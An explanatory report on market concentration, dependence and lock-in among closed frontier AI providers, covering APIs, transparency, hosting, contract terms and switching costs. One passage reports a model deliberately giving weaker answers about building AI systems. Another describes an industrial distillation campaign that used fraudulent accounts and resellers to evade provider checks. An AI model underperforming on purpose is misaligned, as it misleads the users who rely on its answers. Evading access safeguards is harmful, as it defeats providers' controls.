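# Lock-in and dependence on single providers of closed frontier AI systems

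## What it means to depend on a closed AI system

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes a very large number of computer chips and produces a set of *weights*, which are billions of learned numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most frontier developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the model over the internet. Such a model is called a *closed model*, and the best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, such as Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, though the developer may keep the training data and code secret. A *fully open model*, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, comes with the data and code as well.

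Anyone who builds work around a closed model relies on another company to keep answering their requests. How much that matters depends on the steps between a request and its answer, and on who controls each step.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a small software firm sells a program to letting agents. When a tenant writes that the boiler is leaking, the program drafts a reply and offers to book a plumber. The firm has no AI model of its own and rents one.

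The tenant's message goes first to the firm's servers, which run the *harness*, the software around the model that builds its prompts, calls tools, keeps its working state and handles failures. The harness adds other text to the message: standing instructions (be polite, never promise a refund), the tenancy record, earlier messages and a description of the booking tool. The firm controls all of this, so it can change the wording at any time and decide what to store.

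The harness then sends the bundle to an *API*, or application programming interface, the channel through which a customer's software reaches a provider's model. It also sends a secret key that identifies the firm's account and the name of the model version the firm wants. The *provider* is the company that runs the model and sells access to it, usually the developer or its cloud partner. From here on, the provider controls nearly everything. It sets the format of requests, the permitted uses, the number of requests an account may send per minute, and the price. It charges by the *token*, a unit of text a little shorter than a word ("boilermaker" might be two or three tokens). It can reject the key, or screen the message and decline to process it.

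If the provider accepts the request, chips in a data centre process the text and produce an answer one token at a time. The provider decides what extra instructions the model receives and which set of weights runs under the model name the firm requested. The firm sees only the output. The data centre and its chips may belong to a third company. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the parties to AI supply chains by role and lists infrastructure companies, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, separately from model providers, with intermediaries and user-facing firms further down the chain. The letting-software firm, which is user-facing, has a contract with the provider and probably none with the owner of the chips.

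The provider returns the answer with a token count for billing, and may keep a copy for as long as its terms allow. If the answer calls for the booking tool, the harness books the plumber, adds the result to the bundle and sends it all to the model again. Programs that work through a task by calling a model repeatedly are called agents, and they make far more calls than people do. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) studied traffic on a marketplace that passes requests to dozens of developers' models. In October 2026, accounts that behaved like agents averaged 112 turns per conversation, compared with 6 for accounts that behaved like people. The agent-like accounts averaged 86,200 tokens per request, compared with about 3,500 for the others. A refusal or an outage at any turn can stall the whole task.

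### The same request on a downloaded model

Now the firm downloads the weights of an open-weight model, installs them on its own machine and points the harness at that machine. Everything up to the API call works as before, but almost everything after it changes. The tenant's message stays on the firm's machine, and no outside company meters the tokens or screens the text. The model also stays the same until the firm replaces it, because no one can recall a file already on the firm's disk.

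The firm takes on the provider's work in exchange. It pays for chips and electricity whether or not any tenant writes, repairs the service at any hour, and is responsible for whatever filtering the model needs. The downloaded model may also draft worse letters. One remedy is *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The firm could collect fifty thousand good drafts from a stronger model and train its own on them, if the stronger model's terms permit that.

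In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the open-weight developer Reflection, compares using a closed model to renting and using an open-weight model to owning. The comparison is fair for the downloaded copy, but it overstates the owner's independence. The owner still has to get chips from a supplier and relies on the developer for the next version, which the developer may choose not to release.

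Many firms rent an open-weight model from a hosting company rather than run it themselves. They use an API key and pay per token for a model running in a remote data centre, as they would with a closed model. But several hosts often compete to serve the same open-weight model on OpenRouter, where the number of hosting companies rose from 78 to 131 in a year, so a firm can change hosts and keep the same model. With a closed model, it can at most choose among the sellers the developer has approved. In a September 2026 survey for VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of responding enterprises could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

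### Concentration, dependence and lock-in

People often confuse market concentration, dependence and lock-in. A market is concentrated when a few sellers receive most of the revenue. *Dependence* means that a particular user would lose something important if one provider's service stopped or changed. *Lock-in* is dependence that persists because the *switching cost* exceeds the expected gain from moving. The switching cost includes the money, time, lost quality and risk involved in a move.

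To illustrate the last definition, suppose the letting-software firm pays its provider $10,000 a month, a rival offers equal quality for $7,000, and rewriting and retesting the harness would cost $50,000. The lower price would save $36,000 over one year, too little to justify switching, but $72,000 over two years, which is enough. Whether the firm is locked in therefore depends partly on how long it expects the rival's advantage to last. In a market where new models arrive every few months, a cautious buyer will not count on two years.

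A market can be concentrated without making its customers dependent on one seller. For example, a firm that uses a model to sort incoming mail by subject might have only two sellers to choose from. If it keeps accounts with both, a practice called *multi-homing*, and its short prompt works equally well on either model, it can use one seller when the other fails.

A firm can depend on a single provider even when the market isn't concentrated. Forty hosts might offer the same open-weight model, while a firm that uses it to answer tenants has an account with only one. If that host fails on a Friday afternoon, no tenant gets a reply until Monday. The firm depended on its host, even though it could have ended that dependence by spending an hour setting up a second account.

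Lock-in can arise among the same forty sellers if each stores customers' material in its own format. After three years, the firm has case notes, tool settings and half-finished jobs in one seller's format that it cannot export. It lacks *portability*, the ability to take data, settings and working state from one provider and use them with another, and none of the other thirty-nine sellers can offer a discount large enough to make up for that. Lock-in in this strict sense always includes dependence, but a customer can face a high cost of leaving without being dependent. A letting agency with a steep termination fee on a chatbot its staff never open would lose nothing if the chatbot vanished.

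Using several AI models does not necessarily protect a company from dependence. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 large companies and found that 81% were testing or running models from at least three families. Less than a year earlier, the share had been 68%. But the executives favoured different models for different jobs, such as customer support and programming. A company that uses three models this way, without a fallback for each job, has three dependencies instead of one. Even a fallback may share a weakness with the model it replaces, because nominally separate models can rely on the same cloud company or chip supplier, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*.

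### Who depends

Marciniak, writing about fundamental rights in the European Union, sees the greatest danger when four conditions occur together: the service matters for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and there is no effective way to have them reviewed. The article is a narrative review and offers no measurements, but the conditions work well as a checklist, and different users face different ones.

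An individual with a chatbot subscription has no say over the terms and can see little of how the system works, but can open an account with another provider in minutes, losing only some saved conversations and habits. The tenant with the leaking boiler is worse off in one respect, because they never chose a provider. Employees are often in the same position, since their employer picks the system that schedules or assesses them. The employer may not be able to inspect how the system works either.

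Firms that build products on a model have more at stake and more bargaining power. Hopkins and colleagues note that large customers can influence providers, and that applications built around one model's quirks are costly to move to another. A firm's supplier may also compete with it. Menlo Ventures, an American venture capital firm, estimates in its annual report on business spending, *2026* (2026), that sales of the AI laboratories' own programming agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. The rest of that market, much of which runs on the same laboratories' models, reached $10 billion.

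Unlike most commercial users, researchers need old models to stay available unchanged. Providers first announce that a version will be retired (*deprecation*) and later switch it off (*shutdown*). A linguist who measured a model's errors in March cannot repeat the measurement after a shutdown in September, and neither can anyone who doubts the result. Researchers who study the providers themselves also need the cooperation of the firms they are evaluating. Marciniak adds that gifts of computing time may steer university research towards topics that suit the giver's platform.

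A public body has legal duties that a shop does not. A benefits office must keep paying claimants and be able to explain its decisions to the people they affect, so an outage or an opaque model can put it in breach of its obligations. Public purchasing rules also make it difficult to change supplier quickly. A country's hospitals, banks and ministries may each have a sensible second supplier, but if all the suppliers are subject to the same foreign government, a single decision by that government can affect every one of these institutions.

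### The market in December 2026

The leading closed models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Microsoft matters more as a seller than as a developer. Its Copilot assistant, which has used OpenAI's models since its launch, had the widest adoption in Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a July survey of 3,003 American business decision-makers. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the latest Menlo report, breaks down American enterprises' spending on open models: 61% for Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, 15% for DeepSeek, 11% for Zhipu's GLM, 7% for Llama, from the American company Meta, and 3% for Qwen. Open-weight models therefore have a dominant developer too, but customers keep the weights after a dispute with Moonshot.

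A frequently cited statistic about closed models is that three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' API use. Kostanyan used it in September 2026 to argue for open weights, and credited Menlo. The figure comes from December 2025, when the previous edition of Menlo's report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Between 7 and 25 November 2025, a research firm asked 495 American decision-makers, all at companies already using AI, what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each deployment, checked them against public financial figures where any existed, and treated the result, which did not come from counting requests or invoices, as an approximation of dollars spent.

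It is also unclear whether the 88% measures spending or usage. Tully and colleagues called the three separate shares "spend" and their sum "usage". The two can differ considerably because open-weight models are cheap. Menlo Ventures now estimates that these models account for 19% of enterprise usage but 4% of spending. For a year earlier, it now gives them 11% of usage and, in the figures 岳 reports, 6% of spending, whereas the 2025 edition gave a single figure of 11% for the whole market. The 88% therefore probably mixes the two measures. Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), published in July, measured only usage and gave the same three companies 32%, 25% and 20%, or 77% together.

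Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund* (Dina, 2026) put its stake at about $14 billion. This is more reason for caution about the ranking than about the total. Wang and colleagues work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and their survey gave OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Each survey gave first place to the company its publisher had invested in. Some of the gap between the surveys reflects sampling rather than bias, since the Andreessen Horowitz sample left out start-ups, including the AI coding companies that use a great many tokens.

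The 88% figure is out of date. A September 2026 Morning Consult survey for Menlo covered roughly 400 American decision-makers who together control more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). In the new figures, Anthropic receives 55% of enterprise API spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, for a total of 95%. Concentration grew more than the rise from 88% to 95% suggests, because so much of the spending moved to one firm. Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding the squares. For the top three sellers, the sum was 2,770 in 2025 and 4,067 in 2026. The 2023 American merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

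Providers rank differently by number of customers than by dollars spent. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported that of 162 enterprises naming a main platform for building agents in August, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. In VentureBeat's September survey, Google led, with 68% of enterprises using its cloud or its models in production, compared with 41% for OpenAI. Heavy users probably account for much of the difference between customer counts and dollar shares. SaaStr notes that the average enterprise in Menlo's sample spent about 2.5 times what it had planned on AI, while the median one spent about 1.2 times, so the dollar shares mostly reflect the choices of a small group of very large buyers.

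A provider can lose market share without losing customers. Menlo estimates that total enterprise spending on deployed AI grew 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026. If API spending grew at a similar rate, Google's API revenue from enterprises would have more than doubled even as its share fell from 21% to 9%.

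## How secrecy, hosting and contracts keep control with the developer

The companies that lead this market sell access to models that almost nobody outside the companies has examined. They publish little about how they made the models, though this secrecy is more recent than the technology. They run the models on machines that they or their cloud partners control, and they make customers accept terms that forbid copying.

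### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Until about 2019, AI laboratories usually published their methods and often their models too. In February of that year OpenAI, then a non-profit, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of text, but released only a small version. It held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

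OpenAI moved further from open release with GPT-3 in 2020. It published a paper that gave the model's size and the makeup of its training data, but it never released the weights. Outside developers used the model through an API.

With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI also began withholding the model's technical description. Its technical report left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing budget, data and training method, citing first competition and then safety. Google's report on its PaLM 2 model, two months later, also left out the size and architecture. In 2019, OpenAI had defended at length a nine-month delay in fully releasing GPT-2, but it withheld GPT-4's details permanently with one sentence of explanation.

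### What developers withhold

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which tracks what developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 pass-or-fail criteria: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use. The team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models as of May 2025, and seven did. It researched six more companies, including Anthropic, from public documents. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, which raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

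The average final score was 41 out of 100. The table gives the percentage of available points that five of the thirteen companies earned on selected topics, with their total scores in the last row.

| Topic | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | DeepSeek | IBM | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its training data | 25 | 33 | 8 | 17 | 100 | 31 |
| Size and makeup of the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 15 |
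| Computing power and energy | 0 | 11 | 0 | 44 | 100 | 26 |
| Basic facts about the model | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 100 | 38 |
| Rules on acceptable use | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 69 |
| Total score | 46 | 41 | 35 | 32 | 95 | 41 |

The leading closed developers explain what customers may do with a model but say hardly anything about how they built it. None of the thirteen companies disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reports results on. A buyer comparing two models by their test scores therefore can't tell how much of either score is due to test material in the training data.

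The totals measure how much developers disclose, which is different from how much control they keep. DeepSeek scored below OpenAI even though anyone can download DeepSeek's model, because releasing the weights earns only one point out of a hundred. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

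The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but this probably overstates the decline in transparency because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 criteria, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. The companies' behaviour is better evidence of a decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Some also stopped disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

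Wan and colleagues take IBM's transparency score of 95 as a sign that secrecy is mostly a company's own choice, since nothing in the market stopped IBM from disclosing. That is true of IBM, but IBM had much less to lose than the developers of larger models. It put the whole cost of its small Granite model at $10 million, whereas the developers that disclose least about their computing power are the ones that outside analysts believe used the most.

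Closed developers also withhold some of the text their models produce. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps are unusually good training material for a rival because they show how to reach an answer. When OpenAI launched its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw steps and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Customers still pay for the hidden tokens, and some providers return them encrypted for the customer's software to send back with the next request. DeepSeek's R1, released four months after o1, displayed its reasoning, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) describes as unusual for the time.

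### What hosting permits

Secrecy would achieve much less if customers received a copy of the model, since they could then examine how it works. Hosting prevents that. It also lets the developer monitor how customers use the model, charge for each use and change the model later, because every request passes through the developer's machines. A seller of copies lacks these powers.

The provider can log requests and use the logs to see what customers are building, to catch accounts that break its rules and, where the terms allow it, to train models. Customers can't always find out how long the provider keeps the logs. In the transparency index, OpenAI earned the point for disclosing its policy on keeping and deleting data, and Anthropic didn't.

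Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, illustrates several of the other powers. Anthropic could not have used them if customers had run copies of the model from their own disks. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the model blocked some questions about cybersecurity and biology and gave deliberately weaker answers about how to build powerful AI models. On 12 June, the day it received an order from the American government, Anthropic switched the model off for all users worldwide. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic's system passed some cybersecurity requests and some routine programming requests to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Subscribers also learned that they would soon be able to use only half of their allowance on Fable 5 before paying extra, though Anthropic then postponed the limit.

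Customers notice some of these interventions more easily than others. The firm from the previous section that drafts letters for letting agents would notice a refusal at once. A slightly worse letter is harder to interpret. It could result from chance variation, a change to the provider's hidden instructions, or *quantisation*, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model costs less to run. To tell these causes apart, or even to be sure that anything had changed, the firm would have to run the same few hundred test messages every week and compare the results, which few small firms do.

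The developer keeps control even when customers buy access through another company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude models on their cloud services, but their customers got Fable 5 back only after Anthropic restored it on its own platforms.

### Models for approved customers

A provider that checks every request can also restrict a model to customers it chooses. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations responsible for important software and infrastructure so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Everyone who uses the repaired software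 benefits, but companies outside the programme could not use the model to check their own code.

Access has since widened in steps. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the successor model was available inside Claude Security, the company's own security product, and would soon reach partners' security tools. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced a formal application process with three levels of access for security professionals who pass the company's checks. Every level includes a Mythos model.

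Mythos is therefore no longer exclusive to the original Glasswing partners, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. That decision matters more because Anthropic's generally available models are not a fair substitute. Anthropic describes their safeguards as conservative and says they block most cybersecurity work, because attackers could use the same skills. A security consultancy that fails the check can still buy a Claude subscription, but the model may refuse much of the consultancy's work, and paying more would not change that.

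### Models that stay inside the company

Some models are available only to the organisation that developed them, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and they argue that developers will have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves.

A developer's scarcest and most expensive workers are its AI researchers. If a model can do part of their work, the developer can use it to build a better model, which does more of the work, and so on. Using the model this way may eventually be worth more than the revenue from selling it. Selling access also lets rivals use the model to speed up their own research, and this helps them more as models improve. A company that believes the first to reach human-level AI will win most of the market would then do best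 to sell less, or to sell only weaker models, while it pulls ahead.

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues had little evidence to draw on, as they acknowledge, because companies rarely discuss what they run internally. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared, the company had a model as capable. The start-up Safe Superintelligence has said that it will sell nothing until it has built a system that surpasses humans. The first two cases involve delays of less than a year, and companies delay products for many reasons, including testing.

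Developers have not withdrawn from the market since then. Their sales of programming agents have soared, and companies with bills for chips and electricity will be reluctant to give up that revenue. The weaker version of the argument has held up better. Fable 5's poor answers on building AI models are a measure one would expect from a company that wanted to sell a model without helping rivals catch up, though Anthropic may have had other motives. A gap between what a developer uses and what it sells is also enough to matter for dependence, because if a start-up builds programming tools on a competitor's model, the competitor's engineers may be using a better one that the start-up can't buy.

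Outsiders have little chance of seeing this gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that regulation mostly imposes duties when a model is released externally, and requires very little disclosure about development and internal use. But Stix and colleagues read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and concluded that "deploy" could usually cover internal use. A regulator would still have to know that the model exists and then adopt that reading.

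### Patents, trade secrets and copyright

An inventor can protect an invention with a patent or as a *trade secret*. To get a patent, the inventor must publish a description detailed enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention. In return, nobody else may use it without permission, even someone who discovers it independently, until the patent expires, normally 20 years after filing. The owner of a trade secret publishes nothing, and the protection lasts for as long as the information stays secret and the owner takes reasonable care to keep it so. If a developer filed a patent on a training method in 2020, anyone could normally use the method from 2040, whereas the same method kept as a trade secret might never become public.

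AI developers file patents, but secrecy suits their most valuable methods better. A frontier model leads the market for only months, so a 20-year patent is worth little after its first year or two, while the disclosure it requires helps rivals immediately. Patents on training methods are also hard to enforce, because a developer would have to prove that a competitor used its method inside the competitor's own data centre, where training is also kept secret.

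Trade secrecy, however, protects only against theft and broken confidences. Anyone may work out the secret independently or by *reverse engineering*, which means studying a product to learn how it works. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that copyright fills this gap. American copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the data and the training method, an automatic process sets the billions of numbers in a model's weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, which may be all that weights are. Model outputs have the same authorship problem, and several developers' terms assign any rights in the output to the customer anyway.

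If this is right, a developer's legal control over a closed model depends heavily on never handing over the weights. The developer can't withhold the outputs in the same way, because it has to provide them to earn money.

### Terms that forbid competing models

Developers use contracts to try to control how customers use model outputs. In the terms of use that Henderson and Lemley collected, which date from 2023 and 2024, OpenAI barred customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and Google had a similar ban for its Gemini API. Anthropic's ban covered any competing product or service, including the training of AI models, and Microsoft prohibited using its AI services to improve any other AI service. Meta gave away the weights of Llama 2 but prohibited using them to improve other companies' language models, a rule it dropped in 2024. Most of these companies had trained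 their own models on material they collected from the internet without asking permission.

As of late 2024, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction under such terms. Henderson and Lemley think the companies had several good reasons not to.

Developers can easily bind their customers to terms, because most American courts will enforce terms that a website displays clearly enough, and the main AI companies now display theirs that way. But a contract binds only the parties to it. If a customer posts a thousand model answers on a public website, a stranger who never agreed to the terms can train a model on them without breaching the contract.

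The next difficulty is *pre-emption*, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. In the United States, contracts fall under state law and copyright under federal law. If Congress has left something outside copyright so that everyone can use it, a contract that prohibits copying it arguably recreates the right that Congress withheld. Federal appeals courts disagree about this. One line of cases follows *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which the Seventh Circuit held that a contract differs from copyright because it needs the other party's agreement. The Second Circuit took the opposite approach when the lyrics website Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the songs, and the court dismissed its contract claim because it was in substance a copyright claim. An AI company suing over copied outputs would be in much the same position, at least in a court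 that follows the Second Circuit. A customer's promise to pay might help the company, since copyright contains nothing equivalent.

Contract terms that ban customers from competing may also conflict with competition law. A company can generally refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it deals on condition that the customer doesn't compete. In 2024 a federal court in California let a case proceed against LinkedIn over roughly this kind of allegation. Courts took a similar view in older copyright cases. One refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence banned the customer from competing for 99 years.

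These arguments make the terms doubtful but not void. The case law is divided, nobody has tested it on an AI model, and both authors favour leaving bans on competition unenforced, but a judge might disagree. The terms also have some effect without a court ruling. A large company with a legal department will usually obey a clause that might be enforceable, and a provider can close a customer's account for breaking its rules without first proving that the customer broke them.

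### The distillation dispute of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of evading these protections to distill Claude on an industrial scale. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, of which it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, and it said the accounts had reached the model through resellers that disguised the source of the traffic.

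Distillation at this scale requires a way to discard poor answers and a large set of questions on the skills that the new model (the "student") should learn, such as programming or using tools. Avoiding detection is the hard part. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy but honest customer could easily reach.

The method is cheap compared with original research. If each answer had run to 2,000 tokens at $25 per million, the list price of Claude Opus 4.8's output later that year, all 16 million would have cost about $800,000. The student model's developer would still have had to build a capable model first, so the method saves money only on the later stages of training. How much capability the three companies gained is unknown. The evidence for the campaign comes from Anthropic itself, since only the provider has the logs.

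If Anthropic had sued in an American court, a copyright claim would probably have failed because it has no clear copyright in Claude's answers. A contract claim would have had a firmer basis, since whoever opened the accounts had to accept the terms. But Anthropic would have needed to link the resellers' accounts to the three companies, and the ban on training competing models would have faced the objections about pre-emption and competition. Its best claims might have concerned the false identities and the evasion of its regional limits, because those rules govern who may use the service and don't depend on owning the output. Even if it had won, Anthropic would have had to try to collect damages from companies in China. It also would have had no contract to enforce against people who later downloaded an open-weight model from Moonshot.

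Anthropic announced mostly technical measures: better detection of suspicious patterns, stricter checks on new accounts, changes to make outputs less useful for training, and information sharing with other AI companies and cloud providers. Henderson and Lemley had recommended in 2024 that developers rely more on technical measures than on contracts. A provider can use such measures only while the model stays on its machines, and the count of 16 million shows that they are imperfect even then.

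### Recovering the cost of training

Developers have an ordinary commercial reason for these measures. Training a frontier model is expensive, but answering each additional request costs very little. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and costs 2 cents per request to run. If its developer charges 3 cents, it needs 10 billion requests to break even. A rival that obtained the same model for nothing could charge 2.1 cents and make a profit from the first day. If the original developer matched that price from the start, it would need 100 billion requests to break even.

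Published estimates of training costs are rough, partly because developers keep the details secret. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, cites figures of $79 million for the computing power behind GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate of $40 million for GPT-4, about half of Taboga's figure. These estimates leave out most of the research done before the final training run, which can cost more than the run itself. IBM, for example, reported $10 million for Granite, of which $2 million went to the final run of basic training.

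DeepSeek gave away the weights of its R1 model, which cost $2.19 per million output tokens in January 2025, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Taboga notes that no single company could have set R1's price much above the cost of renting chips, because others could offer the same model. DeepSeek also reported low training costs of under $6 million for the main stages, although later analyses questioned that figure.

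A developer's costs explain why it would want some protection, but not why that protection must be this complete or last this long. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it promised to release the weights but still charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and several times that of some other Chinese models. Taboga argues that established companies can keep much of their income even when comparable weights are free, because customers also pay for reliable service, trusted contracts and products that work together, and because switching is costly. A strong model was not enough for Moonshot, which had to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers after K3's release because it could not serve them all.

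## What ties software and users to one model

How hard it is to switch models depends on what a customer has built. The letting-software firm has a prompt, a harness, some unfinished jobs and an archive of old letters, and it may have paid for a specially trained version of the model. It can move some of these to a rival in an afternoon, would have to rebuild others, and can't take a few at all.

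### Prompts

The prompt is plain text, so the firm can send it to any model. It may work less well on a new model, because the firm wrote it by trial and error based on how the old one behaved. For example, if the old model kept offering refunds, the prompt might forbid them three times, and that repetition might make a new model refuse to discuss money at all.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well tuned prompts transfer between models. They used an automatic optimiser to find the system prompt (standing instructions) that best suited each of eleven models. Then they tested each model with the prompts tuned for the others, on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

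The comparison was with the plain prompt that each model had started from, so a firm that moves a carefully tuned prompt to another model should expect to lose whatever the tuning had gained, plus a little more. With a borrowed prompt, the models gave the same answer as before to 90.4% of the questions, so nearly one answer in ten changed even though the average score hardly did. Prompts could also transfer well from one model to a second but badly in the other direction.

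Results on chess puzzles were more mixed. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 combinations in which a prompt tuned for one model was used on another. Accuracy rose in 31 of them, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own tuned prompt, but that prompt made five of the seven other models less accurate. A prompt tuned for Jev, a weak model, improved all seven other models. Tuning started from a single-sentence prompt, which left more room for improvement than a firm's polished instructions would.

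A switch can also happen mid-conversation, for instance when a provider fails and the harness moves to a substitute. The new model then has to continue from another model's answers. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models. The study had one model write every turn but the last and a second model write the last, then compared the result with a conversation the second model had written alone.

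Switching models changed scores on questions about a passage of text by at most about 0.04 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a test of following instructions that pile up from turn to turn, the effects ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. The biggest gain came when GPT-5 nano, a small model, took over from the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because it copied the careful format of the earlier answers. Between 22% and 25% of the switches had a statistically significant effect, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. But averaged over all 72 pairs of models in the published tables, switching raised scores by only 0.004 on the first test and 2 percentage points on the second.

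The average loss from moving a prompt or a conversation is therefore small, but the loss varies from one move to another. A firm cannot predict from these averages how well its move to a particular model will go, so it has to test that move.

### Replacing a retired model, step by step

Verint, an American company that sells software for customer-service centres, has made such testing routine. It has more than a dozen products that use language models, and it has had to replace a model about once a year as providers retire old versions. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The model in this system receives a question and some source documents, and it produces either an answer with citations or a statement that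 it can't answer.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose candidates that meet the company's rules on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and hosting region.
2. Drop any model that can't keep to the output format the software expects.
3. Count the "I don't know" answers and compare correctness with the old model's.
4. Drop any model that declines noticeably more often, responds more slowly or answers less correctly.
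5. Check the style of the remaining models' answers, and adjust the prompt and retest if necessary.
6. Pick the models that together cover every region and type of input, weighing price against quality.

The third step is the hardest, because people are too slow to grade thousands of answers and automatic graders make mistakes. Verint used another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, as the grader. To check its reliability, three people then graded 146 answers without seeing the automatic grades. On the company's own test questions, the best version of the grader passed about 90.5% of the answers the people judged correct, but also 37.5% of those they judged wrong.

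Those two rates can be used to correct the scores. If a share *p* of a model's answers is correct, the grader will pass 0.905*p* + 0.375(1 − *p*) of them. When the pass rates of two models differ by 5 points, their true correctness therefore differs by 5 ÷ (0.905 − 0.375), or about 9 points. Both rates come from small samples, so Casey and colleagues used a Bayesian method that carries this uncertainty into the comparison and gives a range for each difference. The hand-graded answers can be reused to check a new grader when Claude 4 Sonnet is itself withdrawn.

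Eleven models passed the first step. Two open-weight models from OpenAI failed the second because they couldn't produce the required format consistently. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had the same fault until Verint added examples to its prompt. Three more models dropped out because the analysis could not show that they beat the old model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped out because it was too slow. The table gives the five that remained. The correctness columns show the gain over Claude 3 Haiku in percentage points, and the last column counts four hosting regions outside the United States.

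| Model | Gain on company's questions | Gain on public questions | Price | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8 | 8.2 | High | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.8 | 6.4 | Low | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1 | 5.6 | Middle | 1 |
| Nova Pro | 5.6 | 6.8 | High | 2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 4.9 | 4.8 | Middle | 1 |

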